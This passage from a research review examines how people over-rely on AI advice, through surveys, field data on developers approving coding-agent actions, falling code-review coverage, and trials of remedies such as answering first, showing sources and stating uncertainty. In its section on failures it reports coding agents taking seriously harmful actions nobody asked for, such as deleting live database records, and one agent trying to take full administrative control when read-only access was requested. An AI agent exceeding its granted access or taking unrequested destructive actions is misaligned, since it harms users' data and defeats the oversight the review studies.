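General trust in generative AI made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for confidence on the particular task. In one of the investment experiments, general distrust of AI didn't make people less responsive to its recommendations.

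Thinking less about a task that the AI does well can be sensible, and the survey can't show whether people's confidence in the AI was justified. As in the puzzle experiments, cause and effect could also be reversed, with people feeling more confident in the AI because they hadn't noticed its mistakes.

In their written answers, 44 of the 319 people gave lack of time as a reason for not thinking critically. One, a sales worker who had to meet a daily quota to keep the job, wrote that they "don't have much room to ponder over the result". Another 83 mentions concerned trusting or relying on the AI, while 58 people had trouble judging its answers and 55 considered the task trivial. The count for lack of time is probably too low, since it includes only people who thought to mention it.

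### Answers that sound right

Members of the public give a similar account. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) surveyed 1,500 consumers in the United States and Britain in April 2026. Some didn't use AI, and between 1,045 and 1,165 AI users answered each question about using it. About 30% of users said they regularly checked a chatbot's answers, 35% only sometimes, and 35% rarely or never. Yet nearly 90% said checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility.

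When F-Secure asked why people didn't question an answer, 47% said they stopped if it sounded right, and 22% said they didn't always have the time or energy to check. People could choose several reasons. F-Secure also asked separately what stopped people from checking. The most common reasons were that they had no reliable source to check against (38%) and that the answer was already good enough (34%). Only 19% said checking took too long.

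The answer itself and being tired or rushed could both explain why people stop, although F-Secure concludes that only the answer does. A person with a free afternoon and a person with five minutes may both stop when an answer sounds right, but the person with five minutes may need much less convincing. She would still tick "sounds right", because that is what she noticed.

The survey also doesn't support F-Secure's claim that people check no more carefully when the subject is sensitive. A third of users had asked for personal advice on health, money or relationships, but the published results don't break down checking by subject. In one place in the results, the 35% figure for people who rarely or never check refers to chatbot answers in general, and in another it refers to answers that sound confident. If the question was about confident answers, people may check other answers more often.

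F-Secure sells security products, so it benefits when people worry about AI. A month before the survey, F-Secure's *Consumers Don’t Fully Trust AI* (2026) presented the public's wariness as an opportunity for companies to sell AI-powered protection. Self-reports of checking are also weak evidence, because people may exaggerate a habit they consider responsible and they differ in what they count as a check. Among F-Secure's respondents who checked, one in five asked the same chatbot again, which is likely to repeat any mistake.

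A survey from Finland is more reassuring. According to Traficom's *Artificial intelligence is becoming more common in everyday life* (2026), consumers treat information from AI with caution and check it against other sources. Traficom, the government's transport and communications agency, does not sell security software, but its survey also relied on self-reports.

### Developers who know the risks

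Many software developers now use coding agents, AI systems that write code, run commands, open files and install software. An agent may ask permission before each action, so the developer has to judge the actions as well as the finished code. An action can do damage that isn't visible in the code, for example by deleting data or exposing a password.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used such agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly less likely than the others to often approve some actions without close review (61% compared with 67%).

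Nearly three quarters of the developers had reason to be skeptical because they knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of these developers, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly.

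Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Some developers may have learned about the risks from their own mishaps, and those who follow security news may be more willing to admit that they click through prompts. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing about AI's failures leads people to check more. Developers who were more concerned were more likely to take some precautions, such as removing sensitive details before giving the agent a task, but they were not more likely to use safeguards during the work.

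Developers who inspected diffs, which list the lines an agent has added or removed, less often approved four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without careful review. These developers may tend to check details in everything they do, but a diff also gives them something concrete to check, which general worry about AI doesn't.

Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and a paid survey site. They kept 203 of 583 submissions; those removed included duplicates, bot responses and rushed answers. The percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for developers in general.

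### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 of the company's pull requests, made by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

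The average developer proposed 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. More people were also submitting changes, so the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle.

The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The table applies the human-review percentages to every 100 changes that the company used to handle. Its figures are rough because the published percentages and totals may not cover exactly the same months.

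| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but human review still didn't keep up with the number of changes. Written comments rose only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approving about twice as many without commenting. It looks as though each reviewer had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and most of the extra work got a quick approval or no human review.

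Silent approvals, like the radiologist's 16-second "normal", may or may not follow a careful reading. Developers' accounts suggest that some do not. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the number and size of AI-assisted changes, together with pressure to be productive, can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews.

Trust in AI doesn't seem to have led the company's reviewers to skim. Changes that the company had labeled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion, after He and colleagues accounted for the author, the month and the size of the change. The volume of work and company policy better explain the drop in coverage. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and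 automatic approval, so no hurried reviewer decided to skip those checks.

The share of changes that undid an earlier one, a rough sign of mistakes, did not rise. This suggests that obvious failures did not become more common, but a mistake is undone only if someone notices it, and people were now looking at a smaller share of the code. The AI reviewers may also have caught some of the errors humans would have caught before. The results come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, with no comparison company that lacked the target.

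### Approving, interrupting and correcting agents

Experienced users of Claude Code, a widely used coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, let it act without asking permission more often than newer users do. When Anthropic collected its usage data, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it approve its own actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did it in more than 40%.

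Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Users who let the agent run have to interrupt it when it goes wrong, whereas those who approve every step can refuse the next action instead. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent and haven't necessarily stopped supervising it.

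A developer can approve fewer of an AI agent's actions and still oversee it better. Suppose that, in a hypothetical case, an agent takes 40 actions to complete a task and one is a mistake. A developer who approves each action by hand, but barely reads the requests by the end, has a 10% chance of spotting it. Another approves nothing by hand but reads and tests the finished code, and has a 60% chance. However, if the mistake was deleting the only copy of a database, the second developer would find out too late. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, based on its own AI's classification of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents.

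Manual approval can also become a reflex. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. The high approval rate for actions is partly expected, since most actions are harmless. But in a test with 1,053 paid professionals, only 13.6% rejected a clearly dangerous command that researchers had inserted among the requests. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

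Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most manual approvals with its own automated check, so it had an interest in making human approval look weak. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. People who click quickly may also get through more requests, which could account for part of the decline.

The rise in interruptions is limited evidence of careful oversight. According to Anthropic, people interrupted to supply corrections or missing technical details in about a third of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have supervised it differently from the start. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with more safeguards or closer attention to individual actions.

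Independent records suggest that most correction happens after the agent has finished. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to make their logs public. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. Counting only approvals and interruptions would miss nearly all of this pushback.

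Users can often notice faulty code without reading it carefully because the program crashes, but security flaws give no such warning. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote practically all the code the developer kept. That code introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code people wrote themselves, according to an automated scan. Developers in these sessions kept 65% of what the agent wrote, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny. The developers had volunteered for logging and worked on public projects, so they may not be typical.

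*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes supervision as a set of changing practices that start before the agent acts, when developers configure it and plan the work. For example, a developer who gives an agent no access to customer data prevents some errors that she would otherwise have to catch when approving its actions, but a count of her approvals does not measure this kind of supervision.

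Outside coding, researchers at Stanford analyzed about 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, using a tool that kept the text private. Anthropic reports in a summary of their results that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word, and that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks. People can adapt a text without verifying it, for example by rewriting a letter in their own style but leaving a wrong date in place.

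### When something goes wrong

Accident reports help explain how a failure happened, but how much haste contributed is hard to judge from them. Suppose people were short of time in 80 of 100 accidents involving AI advice. If people are also short of time in 80% of ordinary decisions, there is no sign that haste made accidents more likely. Investigators would need to know how often rushed people made the right decision, and those cases don't produce accident reports.

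Anthropic examined coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting records from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with the automated check, 2.4% did. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose how to approve actions, so people with riskier projects may have preferred to do it by hand. The percentages also can't be applied to sessions that weren't flagged.

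These incidents show that serious harm can occur even after a person approves an agent's action, but not whether that person was rushed, overly trusting or unable to understand the request. For an agent to delete live records, it must also issue the wrong command, and someone must have given it access to the database. Whether the loss is permanent depends on the backups. More time might have helped the user notice the command, but it would not have changed the command itself, the agent's access or the backups.

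In one near miss at the company, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information and the agent tried to set up full administrative control, but an automated check stopped it. A person would have had to compare the permissions in the request with the ones the employee had asked for, an easy task that becomes tedious when repeated fifty times a day.

### Comparing the field with the laboratory

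A heavier load went with quicker acceptance among both the code reviewers and the people who recommended jokes to a long queue of customers. The decline among Anthropic's testers resembles the result of the experiment with 50 biographies, where people accepted more wrong suggestions as the session went on. The developers who knew about incidents but still approved actions without close review resemble the investors who followed a bank's chatbot even after learning that the bank had an interest in their choice.

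The surveys and experiments differ on how much time matters. Survey respondents considered lack of time much less important than their confidence in the AI or the plausibility of its answer, but extra workload clearly changed behavior in some of the experiments. People may misjudge how much time pressure affects them. Several participants in the missile-planning experiment realized only afterwards that they had been too pressed to think of using the computer. The surveys also covered many tasks with no deadline, where time may have mattered little.

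Field studies provide much less evidence about underreliance. Researchers could measure it in the face-matching experiment only because they knew the right answers. In the coding logs, users deleted about 30% of agent-written code before saving their changes. Some of that code was presumably fine, but nobody recorded how much.

For the same reason, the field evidence can't show whether time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice or just more advice overall. The software company's records are the best evidence available, and they show less human review without a rise in the share of changes that developers had to undo. A company could learn more by adding known, harmless errors to its reviewers' queues in busy and quiet weeks and counting how many they caught.

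## Trials of ways to make people check

Like a general warning, a remedy that makes people accept fewer of an AI's errors may only make them reject more advice, right or wrong. It may also double the time they spend on each case. To judge a remedy, researchers need to know how much wrong advice and how much right advice people still accept, and how long they spend on each case.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

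One simple remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this, where people judged whether defendants were guilty.

In the first, 150 Spanish participants read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed toward guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating.

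In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the rating were right at first, but only 43% were right in their final verdict, after seeing it. Of the people who saw the rating before judging, 37% were right. The gap between 66% and 37% shows how much harm the wrong rating did, but to see whether judging first helps, we have to compare the final verdicts, 43% and 37%. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 9 points worse to 22 points better for those who judged first.

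Few people adopted the AI's wrong rating. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI and 32 gave the right verdict. The other 32 must have chosen a "medium" probability of guilt, the only remaining option. The wrong advice seems to have left people unsure more often than it convinced them, so counting only those who accepted it would have missed most of the harm to accuracy.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer evidence, and the AI was wrong in three of the cases. Wrong advice again pulled people's judgments toward it. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 among those who hadn't. But when people confirmed or changed the AI's ratings, about 30% of each group correctly judged all three cases in which the AI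 was wrong.

Agudo and colleagues conclude that an AI's error can lead people to a wrong decision even after they have judged accurately themselves. Their second experiment is weaker evidence for this than the first, because people gave their own judgment on a 100-point scale but responded to the AI's rating by choosing high, medium or low. Someone who said 70 and then chose "medium" may not have changed her mind. The researchers suggest that people should decide, the AI should offer a second opinion, and a third party should settle disagreements. This would also take up the third party's time.

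### Cognitive forcing

Having people decide before they see the AI's advice is one of several designs called cognitive forcing functions, which are meant to make people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have the same purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

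Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, people had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while they saw a message that the AI was processing the image.

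When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its advice 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% in the forcing versions. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time in the ordinary versions, 27% in the forcing versions and 49% with no AI at all. The forcing versions therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

Over all the questions, though, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing therefore lost nearly as many right answers as it gained by helping people catch errors. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would gain about one correct answer per 100 questions and lose about five.

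Later results are similar or worse. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarizes several trials in which forcing and similar remedies reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

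*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a trial that measured how people responded to right and wrong advice and how long they took. In the trial, 400 people in the United States each answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in two pictures. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good, and answered again. One group saw plain advice with an explanation. The second group saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. The third saw red highlighting on words to which the model had given a lower probability when generating them. The fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

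The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Relative time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | – |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | About the same |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | Longer |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | Longest |

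Highlighting and leaving out the answer made people reject more wrong advice, but they seem to have rejected more right advice too. The disclaimer reduced acceptance of wrong advice by less, but it did so without reducing acceptance of right advice, and it took little extra time. That is surprising for a general warning, and the evidence is thin. Each percentage is based on no more than about 100 answers, and the disclaimer brought no clear improvement in the estimation task. People also saw it only four times, and they would probably stop reading it if it appeared under every answer for a year.

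### Advice first or second, with a timer

None of these trials gave people a deadline. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, by Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues at Harvard University, compares advice given before people answer with advice given after their first answer, both under time pressure and without it. Participants used logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants under time pressure saw one timer for the whole session and another showing a recommended 60 seconds per alien, which they could exceed.

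In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with timers throughout or with none. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half a point. "Poor advice" in the table includes both inferior and wrong medicines.

| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Poor advice accepted, no timers | Poor advice accepted, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
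| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – | 86 | 44 |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |

People who saw the advice first accepted far more poor recommendations when they were timed, but the order made no significant difference without timers. This is one of the strongest signs from the experiments on time pressure that haste leads people to accept more bad advice. But these participants' score fell by only 3 points, which suggests that most of the extra poor recommendations they accepted were for the inferior medicine and not a wrong one.

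An earlier experiment with 159 people, who alternated between shifts with and without timers, found no significant increase (51% to 56%). Swaroop and colleagues think people who had worked against a timer kept working quickly after it was gone. Students in the target-identification experiment had done the same.

Answering first reduced the acceptance of poor advice under time pressure from 59% to 44%, but it took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, so a person could finish about 22 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 29. Over 100 puzzles, the AI would give poor advice on 40. Answering first would stop a person from accepting about six of those 40 recommendations and would take an extra 23 minutes, or roughly four minutes for each one. If only 5 recommendations in 100 were poor and people behaved the same way, it would take about half an hour to prevent each acceptance of poor advice.

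Some people may use the extra time better than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups by how often they accepted poor advice. The group that accepted it less often scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the overreliant group didn't. Part of this difference comes from how the groups were defined, since people who accept fewer errors tend to score higher. But the pattern largely held when the researchers grouped people by their behavior in the first ten minutes and scored them on the next ten.

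On hard, timed puzzles, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised the overreliant group's accuracy from 55% to 70%. The other group was about as accurate when the advice came first, and finished sooner. An employer could use this to slow down only the people who overrely on AI. However, the comparison comes from an exploratory analysis of fewer than 50 people, who saw both kinds of advice.

### Explanations and sources

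An explanation can save time if reading it is quicker than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighted paths reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in the largest mazes. They found no detectable benefit in the small and medium mazes, where people could trace a route themselves without too much effort. Written directions did no better than no explanation.

The mazes were a favorable test because the AI's errors always showed up in the explanation as a path that crossed a wall. Errors in factual or medical claims are rarely so obvious from an explanation. Highlighting part of an X-ray, for example, shows what influenced the AI but not whether its diagnosis is right.

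*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations written by a language model. In its main experiment, 308 people answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, which was right on half of them. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The times in the table are averages over right and wrong answers.

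| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% | 58 seconds |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 79 seconds |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 82 seconds |

People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made both right and wrong answers more convincing. Sources on their own helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but added about 20 seconds per question.

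If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right more than about 75% of the time, they would get more questions right with an explanation alone than with sources alone, because they would accept more of the chatbot's right answers.

Most people (189 of 308) never opened a source, though each had four chances. People spent about twice as long on a question when they opened one. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% of the time if they had not. So people usually stuck with Theta's wrong answer even after opening a source. Some may have glanced at a page without finding the relevant line.

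A few of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves, which gave people a way to spot the error. One answer said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. To catch the mistake, people had to notice the mismatch and do the division, which gives about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictions like this, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations.

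Newer work is somewhat more encouraging about evidence than about explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations didn't increase overreliance in a fact-checking experiment, and participants often used the evidence provided to recognize persuasive but misleading explanations. This supports Vasconcelos's account if overreliance depends on how easily a person can expose an error rather than on whether the AI gives reasons.

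Tatasciore and Loft also tested whether showing more of an aid's reasoning would make up for a shorter time limit in their experiment with uninhabited vehicles, where people caught fewer of the aid's errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25. Seeing more of the reasoning made people's use of the advice more accurate and increased their trust in the aid, but it didn't reduce the harm done by the shorter limit. People in a hurry may still be better off seeing the reasoning.

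In another experiment with uninhabited vehicles, Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw an aid's reasoning used its advice more accurately and made correct decisions faster. But people can also treat the reasoning as a substitute for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could check an aid's advice with a calculator in exchange for a small penalty. Those who saw more of the aid's reasoning checked less, and their decisions were no more accurate. When the stakes were higher, people checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice.

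### When the AI says it is unsure

People with time to check only a few answers would benefit from knowing which are most likely to be wrong. Chatbots can state their uncertainty in words, and the wording strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those with "I am certain it's".

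In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a chatbot expressing uncertainty when it answered medical questions. People who saw these statements relied less on its wrong answers and answered more accurately themselves. First-person statements had more effect than impersonal ones such as "there is uncertainty".

More detail about a model's uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

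| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Individual words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Scores for each step didn't change agreement, but they roughly halved the odds that people would open a link and also reduced web searches. Neither accuracy nor the time people took differed significantly between the groups. As with the vehicle aid, people may have felt that the display had already done some of the checking.

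Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, and they note that models are often overconfident even when wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested eight models and found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would later stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. If people rely on nearly every answer that a chatbot calls certain, they are least likely to check the mistakes it states confidently.

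### Remedies for people in a hurry

Suppose a person has 30 seconds for a case and needs 25 to examine the evidence. If the software adds an explanation that takes 10 seconds to read, she must skip part of the explanation or part of the evidence. The explanation may persuade her even though she has learned less about the case. It would help if it let her do the 25-second check in 10 seconds. The shortage of time may explain why ChatGPT's explanations stopped helping people judge hotel reviews once there was a time limit. Buçinca's 30-second wait would have used up the entire limit in that experiment.

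A remedy for hurried people therefore has to make an error visible at a glance, like the path that turned blue after crossing a wall, or interrupt them only on the cases that most need checking. In an invented example, an AI makes 5 errors in 100 cases and checking each case takes an extra 14 seconds, so checking them all takes about 23 minutes. If the software flags 20 cases as doubtful and they include 3 of the 5 errors, a person can check those 20 cases in less than 5 minutes. But if the flags are no better than chance, the 20 cases will contain only one error on average.

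Selective flags may lead people to treat every unflagged case as safe. A radiologist who spends 16 seconds on a scan tagged "normal" might spend even less if she knew the software would interrupt her when its result was uncertain. Researchers would have to count both the errors she misses on unflagged scans and those she catches on flagged ones.

They would also have to run the trial with a realistic limit on checking. *U-Lens* (2026), which describes a tool for finding doubtful claims in long chatbot answers, gave its 18 participants a fixed number of checks. They chose which statements to check, then prepared a document for someone else to use.
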